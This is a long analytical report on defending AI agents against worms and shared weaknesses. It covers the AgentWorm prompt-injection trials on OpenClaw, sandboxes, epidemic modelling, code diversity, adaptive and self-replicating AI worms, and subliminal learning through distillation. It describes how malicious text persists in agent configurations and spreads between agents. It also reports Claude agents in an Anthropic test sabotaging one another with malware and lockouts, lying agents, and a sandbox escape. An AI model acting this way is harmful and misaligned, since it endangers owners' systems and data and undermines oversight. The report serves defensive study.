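AgentWorm exploited this kind of lasting file. Zhang and colleagues ran several OpenClaw agents on one computer, each with its own files and configuration. The agents could communicate only through a relay that imitated group chats. The researchers infected the first agent by hand, and it then tried to persuade another agent to copy the worm's text into the configuration file that OpenClaw loads at the start of every session.

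The text travelled through a web page, an extension from OpenClaw's public marketplace or a chat message. It carried one of three harmful tasks: collecting information about the computer, wasting its computing power or fetching further instructions from an attacker's server. The researchers tried each combination 50 times with each of five models, for a total of 2,250 trials.

A trial counted as a success only if the worm completed three phases. The text had to reach the configuration file (persistence), the harmful task had to run after a restart (execution), and the agent had to pass the text on when it received an ordinary message in a new chat (propagation). The attack success rate was 63% overall and ranged from 40% to 84% across models. Attacks succeeded most often through extensions (82%), followed by chat messages (55%) and web pages (51%).

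In Zhang and colleagues' trials, success depended more on the route than on the task, but the task made some difference. Collecting information succeeded in 69% of trials and fetching instructions in 57%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that success depended entirely on the route, which is a stronger claim than their figures support.

Repetition also helped the worm. An infected agent could try each target up to three times, with up to eight turns of conversation per attempt. The first attempt succeeded about 46% of the time, averaged over the models. An agent that refuses a malicious request once may therefore accept it later, which is a reason to limit how often a stranger's agent can contact it.

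In 90 further trials, no agent removed the text from its configuration file, and it was still there after five restarts. On average, the agents ran the harmful task at 78–90% of restarts, depending on the route.

The researchers also followed 90 chains of infection for up to five hops. Chains that used extensions averaged 4.8 hops and those that used web pages averaged 4.1, though these averages might have been higher without the five-hop limit. Chains of chat messages averaged only 3.0, because each agent's model had to write the text out again and the instructions became vaguer and less commanding. Extensions and web pages do not deteriorate in this way because each agent points the next one to the same copy.

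Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the attack would probably spread more slowly outside the laboratory. The test chats included no people, whose conversation might distract an agent from a malicious message and who might notice an odd request and step in.

### Blocked commands and carriers

Zhang and colleagues then tested defences with four of the models. Without added protection, attacks on these models succeeded 65% of the time overall. They ran 180 trials for each defence, five for each combination of model, route and task.

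They first added written rules like those OpenClaw users already share. General advice to be cautious lowered the success rate to 55%. Telling the agent to treat outside content as data, not as instructions, lowered it to 53%, a further change too small to mean much with 180 trials. An explicit ban on changing configuration files at the request of outsiders lowered it to 37%. In many of the remaining failures, the agent read both the ban and the worm's text in the same file and followed the worm's text, which gave more specific steps. In the work of Papadopoulos and colleagues, a brief warning had made agents almost immune to harmful beliefs, so the value of a warning seems to vary greatly with the attack.

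The researchers then tried two controls that OpenClaw enforces outside the model. One blocks either all commands or all but a few that read information. The other is a sandbox. The table shows the share of trials in which each phase succeeded.

| Phase | No added defence | Commands blocked | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Execution | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Propagation | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0 |
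| All three | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |

Blocking commands stopped the harmful task but hardly affected the worm's spread. OpenClaw edits files with a separate tool that the block did not cover, so agents could still write the worm's text into their configuration. They could also send chat messages without running a command. The success rate fell to zero only because Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as successful when it completed all three phases. The zero rate is therefore misleading, since most of the agents had become carriers.

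Matsuoka points out that a carrier could turn harmful later if the owner relaxes the agent's permissions or if the worm's task uses a tool that the agent is still allowed to use. The zero for execution may also depend on how the task was written. Zhang and colleagues say the task of fetching instructions can get round a block on commands, but in the defence test it relied on a command, so the block stopped it. A version without the command might have run.

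### Why the sandbox stopped the worm

OpenClaw's sandbox runs the agent's tools in a temporary container. The agent can edit its configuration file there, but the edit disappears with the container when the session ends, and the next session loads the original. The sandbox did not block malicious messages or keep the model from being misled by them. It worked because the worm's text had to survive a restart before the worm could complete its other phases.

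Zero successes in 180 trials would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%. Zhang and colleagues rely instead on the design, arguing that no edit can reach the real file whatever the model does. This is true only if the agent stays inside the container. They did not study sandbox escapes and acknowledge that one could defeat this defence. OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox in July 2026, so owners of very capable agents cannot assume that theirs will stay inside.

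The result also does not show that a sandboxed agent is safe during a session. The researchers checked the stored configuration file, restarted the agent to see whether the harmful task ran, and opened a new chat to see whether the agent passed the worm on. An agent could pass all these checks and still have obeyed a malicious message earlier, for example by sending out a file it was allowed to read. The employee in Anthropic's exercise lost credentials in a single session without any infection. Limits on network access and credentials address this kind of harm, unlike a sandbox that only discards changes.

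Discarding changes also deletes the agent's useful notes. Zha and Wang's proposed defence would let the agent keep some of them, because it locks the configuration files but only screens new memories.

### How many owners use the sandbox

OpenClaw already includes the sandbox, so owners only have to switch it on. To see whether they do, Zhang and colleagues collected every OpenClaw configuration file they could find on GitHub in April 2026. They found 104 files, 82 of which were readable and not duplicates. None of the 82 enabled the sandbox, and only three restricted commands.

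Of 36 backup files from agents that people had run, 29 showed that the agent required a password or similar check from anyone connecting to it. This keeps strangers from controlling the agent directly, but it doesn't stop AgentWorm, whose text arrives in a conversation the agent has already joined.

The survey is weak evidence about OpenClaw as a whole. Only 14 of the files came from active deployments, while the project reported more than 40,000 active agents. The 14 are not a random sample, since people who publish their configuration may be less careful than those who keep it private. Even if they were, finding no sandbox among them would be consistent with up to about 23% of deployments using one. Still, the finding suggests that owners often leave the sandbox off when it is optional.

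Owners avoid such controls partly because they are inconvenient. Zhang and colleagues found 14 complaints about OpenClaw's system for approving commands. One user reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals and went back to an older version. In another case, permanently approving one harmless command also approved the program that runs all other commands. Zhang and colleagues recommend that OpenClaw turn the sandbox on by default, so that an owner has to choose to remove the protection.

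### Contacts, cleanup and the spread of a worm

Owners who cannot prevent every infection can still try to clean agents faster than the worm spreads. Zhang and colleagues modelled this race. Suppose each infected agent contacts *k* others in a cycle, each contact leads to infection with probability *s*, and owners clean a share *g* of infected agents per cycle. While almost every other agent is clean, each infected agent adds *ks* new infections, so the number of infected agents is multiplied by 1 + *ks*. Cleaning then leaves a share 1 − *g* of them. The infection persists if the product of these two factors is greater than 1, which is the same as

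$$\ln(1 + ks) > -\ln(1 - g).$$

The left side is the rate of spread and the right side is the rate of cleanup. If owners clean half of all infected agents in each cycle, the right side is 0.69. Using the overall success rate of 0.63 for *s*, the left side is 0.49 with one contact per cycle, so the worm dies out. With two contacts it is 0.82, so the worm persists.

If the worm persists, the share of infected agents eventually settles at

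$$I = 1 - \frac{-\ln(1 - g)}{\ln(1 + ks)}.$$

The table applies this formula with *s* = 0.63.

| Contacts per cycle | Infected share if owners clean 5% per cycle | Infected share if owners clean 50% per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0% |
| 2 | 94% | 15% |
| 5 | 96% | 51% |

Zhang and colleagues' formula implies that cleanup alone can prevent a large outbreak if it is fast enough, although they conclude that it cannot. With five contacts per cycle, owners would have to clean about 76% of infected agents each cycle, which is demanding but not impossible if a cycle is long. The model does not specify how long a cycle lasts, and cleaning that many agents would be much easier in a week than in a minute.

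Isolating agents from one another lowers *k*, which helps most when owners also clean infected agents quickly. If they clean only 5% per cycle, the worm persists unless each agent averages less than about one contact every 12 cycles, and few agents that work together could operate under that limit.

The model should also use the rate at which agents pass on the text, because the worm can spread even if its harmful task never runs. That rate was 0.70, and with two contacts and half of infections cleaned, the worm would still persist. Using the success rate of zero from the test with blocked commands would wrongly predict that the worm disappears.

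### Evidence from earlier computer viruses

Zhang and colleagues' projection for 40,000 agents assumes that every agent has the same average number of contacts and that the agents aren't divided into separate groups. Under that assumption, the infection reaches its long-run level within about eight cycles for the most easily infected model. Real computer viruses once spread much more slowly than projections of this kind predict.

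*Computer Viruses: A Global Perspective* (White, Kephart and Chess of IBM, 1995) covers six years of virus incidents among several hundred thousand personal computers, mostly in large companies. Fewer than 10% of the thousands of viruses that existed for these machines had caused an incident in the group. A successful virus took months or years to become common. Even then, well-prepared organisations had only about one incident per quarter for every thousand computers.

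The model by White and colleagues also has a threshold, since a virus can become common only if it spreads faster than people remove it. But they found that growth above the threshold can be very slow, even roughly linear, when people share software mainly within small groups. An infected computer in such a group soon shares mostly with computers that are already infected, and the virus reaches other groups only through the few people who share with them. A worm could spread more slowly for the same reason among agents that work mainly within their own teams.

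The comparison has limits because most of these viruses travelled on floppy disks that people carried. White and colleagues noted that network worms had spread within hours or days. Those outbreaks ended quickly once people removed the worm and improved their defences. Agents exchange messages at network speed, so local grouping may slow an agent worm but may not give owners months to react.

The IBM data also suggest why carriers deserve attention. In the early 1990s, viruses that infected program files caused about half of all incidents. Windows often would not start on a computer with such a virus, so as people moved to Windows, they had to remove the virus before they could work. Viruses that infected the start-up area of disks usually let Windows run normally, so people didn't notice them. By the second quarter of 1995, these viruses caused almost 90% of incidents, although they made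 up about 10% of known viruses.

An agent worm could benefit in the same way if owners block only its commands. The block prevents the damage that would have alerted them, so they may clean fewer agents. In Zhang and colleagues' model, this lowers *g* while leaving the worm's ability to spread almost unchanged. Nobody has measured this effect in agents, but the possibility is a good reason to check configuration files regularly even when agents behave normally.

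### Agents that attack each other on a shared machine

Agents can also write malicious code themselves, without an outside attacker. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test based on behaviour the company had seen in real use. Three copies of the same Claude model each had their own virtual machine and the job of rewriting a program on a fourth machine that they shared. Each had to use a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran the test 120 times for each model, and each run lasted four hours.

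The agents undid each other's work and soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. Anthropic describes some of this code as self-replicating malware. No attacker had sent the agents anything, but Cohen's proof allows for malicious code that starts inside a closed group.

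In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict either ended with one agent locking out the others or had not ended after four hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, often after the agents had recognised that their instructions conflicted. Agents that reached a truce often removed their malicious code and asked a person to decide. Some truces came after sabotage, because in some runs with Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview, an agent locked out its rivals and only later restored their access.

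Anthropic set up the conflict deliberately, so these results do not show how often such conflicts would occur in ordinary work. But they show that giving each agent its own machine is not enough if the agents also share a machine on which each can disable the others. The owner could give each agent a separate copy of the program to work on and have a person or a restricted program combine their work. If the agents have to share a machine, each needs an account that cannot change the others' files, programs or permissions.

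TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* quotes similar advice from Kevin Surace, head of the security company Token. He recommends giving every agent its own identity, few permissions and an isolated place to run, and preventing agents from disabling each other's identities. Surace's company has an interest in selling such controls, but the advice follows directly from what the agents did.

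Agents that run on separate machines and accounts can still exchange messages, which may mislead them. Anthropic also tested agents that had to choose a route using reports from four other agents, one of which lied at a set rate. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. The agents could have detected the liar by comparing reports, but nobody had warned them that one of the other agents might be unreliable.

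A separate agent can reduce this risk by reading untrusted material and passing on only facts in a fixed form. Anthropic warns that this can backfire if the main agent trusts its helper more than the original material. The main agent is then more likely to follow a malicious instruction that gets through the helper than if it had read the instruction directly.

Keeping agents apart also means giving up some cooperation, though perhaps less than expected. In another Anthropic experiment, 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 software projects for security flaws. With Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. However, the cooperating agents processed about four times as much text and searched parts of the projects that the separate agents were not told to examine. In the parts that both groups searched, the two groups found about the same number of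 flaws for the same amount of text. When work divides this easily, an owner can isolate the agents and lose little.

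## Separating program code from that of other systems

An agent that has to stay connected may still escape an attack because it runs different code from the agents around it. This protection depends on what differs between the programs and on whether the attacker can adapt the attack to a new target.

### Copies, varied builds and independent code

People use the phrase "separate code" for three arrangements. One is a separate copy of a program that others also run. Nobody can infect the copy by changing someone else's files, but it has the same flaws as the original, so an attack that exploits one of them works on both.

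Varied builds of a program come from the same source code but differ in details that don't affect its intended behaviour, such as where it keeps its data in memory. An attack that exploits a flaw to overwrite a particular place in memory will usually hit the wrong place on a varied build and crash the program instead of taking it over. The flaw remains, and an attacker who learns the new arrangement can still exploit it.

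Programmers write independent code from a description of the task, without using existing source code, so it may not contain the flaw at all.

| Arrangement | Attack that needs a known memory layout | Attack on a mistake in the program's logic | Malicious text aimed at the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy | Works | Works | Works |
| Varied build | Usually fails | Works | Works |
| Independent code | Fails unless the new code has a similar flaw | Fails unless the programmers made the same mistake | Can work if the framework passes the text to the model |

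Separate code helps agents less than it helps ordinary programs, for the reason given in the last column. A framework's code can limit which text reaches the model and what the model may do afterwards, but it does not determine whether the model follows instructions in that text.

### The case for diversity

In *Building diverse computer systems*, Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997) drew their argument from biology, where diversity makes systems more robust. They accepted that uniform computers have many advantages, but thought people had overlooked the security benefits of variety. They proposed producing varied builds by randomising programs in ways that preserve their specified behaviour.

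Uniformity also saves attackers work. Bain, Faatz and colleagues point out in *Diversity as a Defense Strategy in Information Systems* that most computers run the same few operating systems and applications. Attackers can concentrate on those few, and a single exploit then works against a very large number of machines. In 2003 Daniel Geer and six other security specialists applied this argument to Microsoft Windows, whose dominance they called a monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop.

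Diversity changes the kind of loss an owner faces more than the average amount. Suppose an owner divides a group of agents equally among *m* code bases, and attackers find a way into each with probability *p* during a year, independently of the others. Then

$$P(\text{all lost}) = p^m, \qquad P(\text{some lost}) = 1 - (1-p)^m.$$

If *p* is 10% (an invented figure) and every agent runs the same code, the owner has a 10% chance of losing them all. With four code bases, the chance of losing them all falls to 0.01%, but the chance of losing at least a quarter rises to 34%. The expected loss is 10% of the agents in both cases.

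Running different code on different systems helps when an owner needs at least one of them to survive, as with backups. Maersk recovered from NotPetya because a power cut had taken one server offline. A copy of the same data on an operating system that NotPetya couldn't run on would have survived without the power cut. But if every agent holds the same customer records, a thief needs to break into only one of them, so using several code bases makes a theft more likely.

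Variety in agents' code can also stop a worm from spreading. In the model by Zhang and colleagues, a worm with a 63% success rate persists if each infected agent contacts two others per cycle and owners clean half of the infected agents. If half of all agents run code that the worm cannot infect, then on average only one of those two contacts can be infected, and the worm dies out. This also protects the agents that are still vulnerable to it.

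Both calculations assume that an attack on one code base does not work on another. Programs by different authors often call the same library for compression or encryption, so a flaw in the library exposes them all. They may also follow the same protocol (the rules by which programs exchange data), which can have its own weaknesses. If two systems share a password, an attacker who has it can enter both, however different their code is. Owners can find shared libraries by comparing the component lists of two frameworks, but the lists won't show whether the programmers made the same mistakes.

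### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The best-known evidence about shared mistakes comes from reliability research on N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification. A computer runs all the versions on the same input and accepts the majority's answer. With only two versions, it can detect a disagreement but not settle it. The Airbus A310 had two programs for controlling its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if the programs disagreed for too long. Swedish railways used two programs around Gothenburg and switched the signals to red when the programs' results differed.

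This method works best if the versions fail independently. If three versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a million. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to examine radar data, check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. One condition was whether a set of points fitted inside a circle of a given size. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other.

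Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson gave every student a different set, so that the tests would not remove the same mistakes from all the programs. They then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of an extensively tested reference program. A program failed on an input if it crashed or any of its 241 results was wrong.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. To see whether they failed independently, let *p*ᵢ be the failure rate of program *i*. The chance that two or more independent programs fail on the same input is

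$$P = 1 - \prod_i (1-p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \ne i} (1-p_j).$$

The first product is the chance that no program fails, and the sum is the chance that exactly one does. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026) applies the formula to the failure rates that Knight and Leveson measured, and predicts that about 127 inputs in a million would cause more than one program to fail. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, about ten times as many. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

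The shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved programs from both universities, so they probably didn't arise just because students had the same teachers. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, but rounding can make the results differ in borderline cases. Others forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees. The student with the most experience of similar systems also made several of the shared mistakes.

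About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are difficult for everyone, or that ordinary testing removes unusual mistakes more easily than common ones. They did not think the specification caused these faults, because researchers had already corrected it during an earlier experiment.

The experiment covered one small task. The programs were 327 to 1,004 lines long, and most of the students had worked as programmers for less than a year outside their degrees. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the study. Knight and Leveson stressed in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that it had examined only whether versions fail independently. They had concluded that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it was useless. Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility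 of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at the extreme levels of reliability that life-critical software requires.

Applying these results to security takes care, because a wrong launch decision is not a break-in and many programming mistakes give an attacker no control. But Knight and Leveson chose their inputs at random, whereas an attacker looks for the rare input that causes a failure, so a shared fault that appears once in a thousand random inputs could be very useful to one.

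The same mistake can have different effects in different programs. Two of the students' programs mishandled the 180-degree case, one on 231 inputs and the other on 37. The first program failed on all 37 of those inputs too, so an attacker could have reused any input prepared against the second program on the first. Only about one in six of the inputs that worked against the first program would have worked against the second. Independently written code can therefore reduce the number of attacks that transfer, even when the programs share a flaw.

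### The experiment repeated with coding agents

With language models, writing several versions of a program takes much less work. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents in place of students. They used 23 models in five agent products and asked each model for one version in each of Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests.

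These programs also shared mistakes. Although 27 of them never failed in a million tests, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that encloses three points. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be far larger if the points lie almost in a line.

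Using different programming languages did little to prevent shared failures. Ron and colleagues compared 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs had failed at least once. In 81 of these pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The same was true of 87 of 158 pairs from different agent products. All the agents worked from the same specification, and their models had probably been trained on much of the same data.

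Ron and colleagues also formed every possible group of three programs and let each group vote. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups. However, one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the single-program average, so much of the improvement came from outvoting it. Voting cannot correct a mistake that two members of a group share, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

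Voting would be hard to apply to everything an agent does. Two agents that answer the same email rarely choose the same words, so a program that compared their replies would constantly report disagreements. Voting works better for narrow decisions, such as whether an invoice matches an order. An attacker would then have to mislead most of the voters at once, which is harder if they do not share the weakness the attack exploits.

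### AgentWorm on five models

In the AgentWorm tests, Zhang and colleagues ran the same OpenClaw code in every agent and changed only the model. The table gives the attack success rate for each model.

| Model | All routes | Web page | Extension | Chat message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 84% | 66% | 91% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78% | 73% | 89% | 71% |
| GLM-5 | 56% | 39% | 90% | 39% |
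| Nemotron-3-Super | 56% | 42% | 87% | 39% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 40% | 37% | 53% | 31% |

The choice of model made a large difference when the worm spread through chat messages, which had to persuade the agent. It mattered much less when the worm arrived in an extension, where attacks succeeded about 90% of the time with four of the five models. Switching from Minimax to GLM-5 would have given an owner substantial protection against malicious chat messages but almost none against malicious extensions.

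Kimi was the most resistant model, partly because it often refused to run the harmful task after a restart. The worm's text reached the configuration file in 65% of trials with Kimi, but the task ran in only 48%. Repeated attempts still raised the success rate with Kimi from 22% to 40%.

A less susceptible model would reduce an outbreak without ending it. Zhang and colleagues projected the long-term share of infected agents, assuming that each agent contacts five others per cycle and owners clean half of all infections. The projected share was 58% with Minimax and 37% with Kimi.

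### AgentWorm on Hermes

Zhang and colleagues tested separate framework code by running two frameworks, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, with the same model, Minimax-M2.5. The company Nous Research developed Hermes Agent independently of OpenClaw.

The three original payloads failed on Hermes every time. Hermes scans each extension at installation using more than 65 rules, and the scanner recognised the commands in the payloads. OpenClaw had no such scanner. The failure shows that independent development can help, since another team may include a protection that the first team left out. It does not show that independent code was enough to stop the attack, because OpenClaw's developers could add a similar scanner without changing the rest of their framework.

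Zhang and colleagues then changed the payloads so that the scanner no longer flagged them. The adapted worm succeeded in 57% of 60 trials on Hermes, compared with 91% for the extension route on OpenClaw. With so few trials, the true rate on Hermes could be between about 44% and 68%, still well below the rate on OpenClaw.

| Phase | Success on Hermes |
|---|---|
| Persistence | 77% |
| Execution | 67% |
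| Propagation | 78% |
| All three | 57% |

Part of the reduction came from how Hermes loads extensions. At startup, it reads only a short description of each extension, and it opens the full text when a conversation needs it, so the harmful task does not run automatically at every start. The instruction to spread the worm was written in ordinary language, and the scanner never flagged it.

Independent code can introduce new flaws even as it removes others. Hermes, for example, keeps one personality file for the whole machine, rather than one for each agent as OpenClaw does, so a single malicious change to that file can affect every session on the computer.

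Zhang and colleagues could not test the web route because Hermes blocks pages at private network addresses, which a closed testbed has to use. An attacker with a public website would not face this restriction. The result for extensions therefore does not show how well Hermes would resist the other routes.

The two frameworks also have a lot in common, although their code is separate. Both can install extensions from the same public marketplace, load instructions from files with the same names, and let the owner choose from the same models. Hermes includes a tool for moving an agent over from OpenClaw. Using it on an infected agent might carry the malicious text across, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

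They conclude that the weakness lies in the design the frameworks share, not in one framework's code. The earlier test by Zha and Wang supports this, since their malicious text crossed between frameworks unchanged. Separate code still gave some protection in the Hermes test, because the attacker had to do extra work and succeeded less often. The researchers do not report how long the adaptation took, so the amount of extra work is unknown.

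### The Toronto worm on a mixed network

An attacker who has to rewrite an attack for each new system may decide that most systems are not worth the effort. The worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* removes much of that effort by planning a separate attack for each machine. It used an openly available language model from 2025 that was small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

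The University of Toronto team and its partners tested the worm in 15 seven-day runs on a network of 33 virtual machines, which ran several versions of Linux and Windows Server. In an average run, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained administrator rights on 23.1 machines and started a working copy of itself on 20.4.

The worm exploited 23.1 of the 33 machines, which is 70.0% of the network rather than the 73.8% stated in the paper. The paper's figure matches 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 vulnerabilities identified, so it appears to measure how often the worm gained control after finding a weakness. Copies of the worm ran on 61.8% of the machines, a figure that is consistent with a network of 33.

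The variety of systems on the network did not stop the worm, though it seems to have made some targets harder. The worm succeeded in 72% of its attempts to gain higher rights on Linux machines. It succeeded between 34% and 49% of the time for each of three other kinds of attack: gaining higher rights on Windows, attacking web applications and using stolen passwords. The researchers attribute the difficulty with Windows partly to the model's training data, in which most instructions for administering Windows assume a graphical interface. The experiment had no uniform network for comparison, so it cannot show how much the variety slowed the worm overall.

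Only 44% of the worm's attempts to take control of a machine succeeded, but other copies of it retried the machines where earlier attempts had failed. It reached half of the network after about five days, far more slowly than a conventional worm. That would give defenders who were monitoring the network time to respond, but the test network had no active defences.

The researchers gave every machine at least one weakness, either a published flaw in a particular program or a common type of mistake, such as a default password. On three machines with flaws published in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts by using public information about those flaws. It did not have to discover an entirely new kind of weakness. Each machine could also connect to all the others, and internal barriers would have given the worm fewer opportunities.

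The worm succeeded 55% of the time against common types of mistakes that had no ready-made exploit, compared with 52% for published flaws. This is the most worrying result for the owner of an unusual program. Writing a private program protects it from exploits made for other software, but a careless default password is still easy to exploit even if nobody else uses the program.

The main test also simplified the worm's need for computing power by letting its copies share graphics processors that the researchers provided. In a separate test on machines with their own processors, the worm installed its model and a working copy of itself in 68.8% of 32 attempts.

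### Anthropic's replication tests

In October 2026 Anthropic published tests of whether a model could spread to cheap household devices. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, set up the software needed to run a model on eight of nine types of hardware. These ranged from Apple computers to specialised processors from Google and AMD. Differences in hardware therefore seem to be a weak barrier to an agent that can work out how to install software.

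Spreading over a network was harder. Anthropic used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices and deliberately left an access point on each open without a password. The model GLM-5.2 spread the software to all eight in four of five trials and to seven in the other. No other openly available model completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help.

GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server throughout the test and did not copy itself. It has 744 billion parameters, far too many for the target devices. It installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each target. Anthropic showed that a large model outside the targets can direct the spread of a small one, but not that a small model can spread by itself.

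The network test also provides little evidence about diversity because all eight machines ran the same version of Android and had the same open access point, so the worm did not have to find a flaw or adapt to a different system. Together, this result and the hardware test do not show that a worm can already spread through a house full of different devices.

Slow hardware is another obstacle. The two small models Anthropic considered would need 28 to 150 hours to prepare one new device at the speed it measured on television boxes costing about $55 each. Based on general trends in AI capability, Anthropic projects that a model with about 30 billion parameters will be capable enough by the end of 2026. AFP's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) quotes Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois, who found the research unsurprising but noted that nobody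 had independently verified it.

Tom's Hardware suggests that attackers could build a worm that combines ordinary malicious code with a language model. The worm would use fixed code on familiar machines and consult the model only when something unexpected happened. It would spread quickly among identical systems and slow down when it met a different one, so an owner with unusual code would gain some time but might still be attacked.

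### Protection against fixed and adaptive attacks

Independent code can protect completely against a fixed attack if it lacks the flaw that the attack exploits. A varied build can do almost as well when the attack depends on a particular memory layout. The owner can't be certain of either result in advance, because they usually don't know which flaw an attacker will use, and programmers make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. Independent code is still likely to help, since about half of the faults in Knight and Leveson's experiment appeared in only one program.

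Different code mostly makes more work for an adaptive attacker, who has to examine the new system, may fail several times and may leave signs of the attempts. This work delays the attack, but the delay helps only if the owner notices and responds. Otherwise, a worm that needs five days instead of five minutes will still infect the same machines.

The protection from using a rare framework also depends on the attacker's aims and resources. Somebody who wants to infect as many agents as possible will tend to start with the most popular framework, which favours the owner of a rare one. But an attacker after a particular owner's data will study whatever that owner runs. Rarity protects less when automated attacks take fewer resources, as with the neglected laptop in Papernot's example.

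### The cost of several code bases

Varied builds take the least work of any form of diversity, because programmers maintain one source and each security fix reaches every build. But if the stored files differ, an owner can no longer compare them with a single published fingerprint. Wheeler's check with a second compiler also becomes harder, because it needs a repeatable build. Changing the memory layout each time the program starts avoids these problems, since the files on disk stay identical.

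The Shape of Code estimates that *N* independent versions of a program cost about *N* times as much as one. In the 1986 experiment, the students spent an average of about 48 hours each on a fairly small program, more than half of it on debugging and testing. Coding agents have reduced the cost of writing new versions, but 21 of the 69 attempts by Ron and colleagues failed before the main test.

The larger expense comes after the code is finished. An owner with three frameworks has to follow three sets of security warnings, test three sets of updates and employ people who understand all three. If the same staff have to do this extra work, they may be slower to install urgent fixes on every system. The owner would then have more variety but also more machines with known flaws, which the Toronto worm exploited.

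Private code also receives less scrutiny, and in Anthropic's products the weak points were the parts the company had written itself. An owner who replaces a popular sandbox with a home-made one may avoid attacks on the popular version but introduce simpler mistakes that nobody has found.

Knight and Leveson expected that few projects could afford to duplicate all their software, and thought developers would reserve duplication for the most critical functions. An agent's owner could do the same by keeping one well-maintained framework and using independent code for a few small, important parts, such as the program that checks payments before the agent makes them and the system that stores clean backups. These parts can be simple enough to test thoroughly, and an attack on the agent's framework is less likely to disable them too.

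## Separating base models and the data they learn from

An agent with its own framework, machine and accounts can still be connected to another system through training. Developers often train one model on text that another model wrote. The new model can take on some of the first model's habits even if the text contains no programs, instructions or false statements.

### Training on another model's output

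Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Developers use it to compress large models, pass on particular skills and produce training data. In the simpler method, the student trains on answers the teacher writes. In the other, it trains on the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token, which contain more information than the single token the teacher picks. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) adds that models now also filter training text and judge which of two answers is better, so a model can influence another without writing any of its training data.

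File and network isolation do not block this path. The teacher may run in another country, and its output can still reach the student's developers as a plain text file that no malware scanner would flag. In Cohen's terms, training is a form of interpretation, because it turns data into weights that determine how the agent acts.

A teacher model's output can influence another model in this way only during training, because reading the output doesn't change an agent's fixed weights. A sealed agent is therefore safe from this kind of influence while in storage, but its developers may have trained it on another model's output before sealing it, and its owner may later fine-tune it on such output.

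### The number-sequence experiment

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed that a student model can acquire a teacher model's trait from data that never mentions it. They instructed the teacher to love owls and asked it to continue short lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format, then fine-tuned the student on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more often than before, although it never saw the instruction about owls. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that Cloud, Le and colleagues found this effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model.

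The filter left only numbers, so the signal had to be in which numbers the teacher chose. One explanation is that a model's weights contain accidental links between unrelated things. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that raising the probability of "owl" in a model also raised the probability of "087", and that a prompt containing "087" could make the model favour owls. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) describes a test of this idea that added the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student. If accidental links carry the trait, more noise should help it pass, and it did.

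Accidental links should differ between models, and Cloud and colleagues found no transfer when the teacher and student had different base models. For example, *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GPT-4.1 teacher did not pass its preference for owls to a Qwen student.

### The theorem for shared starting weights

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and student that start from the same weights. If training moves the teacher's weights slightly, a small training step towards the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights partly in the same direction, or at least not in the opposite one. This is true whatever inputs the student trains on, so a student that imitates the teacher's numbers can also move towards the teacher's preference for owls.

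A simplified version for squared errors shows why. Let *d* be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. Let *J* be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on the training inputs respond to small changes in each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jd*. One training step of size *η* to reduce this difference changes the student's weights by

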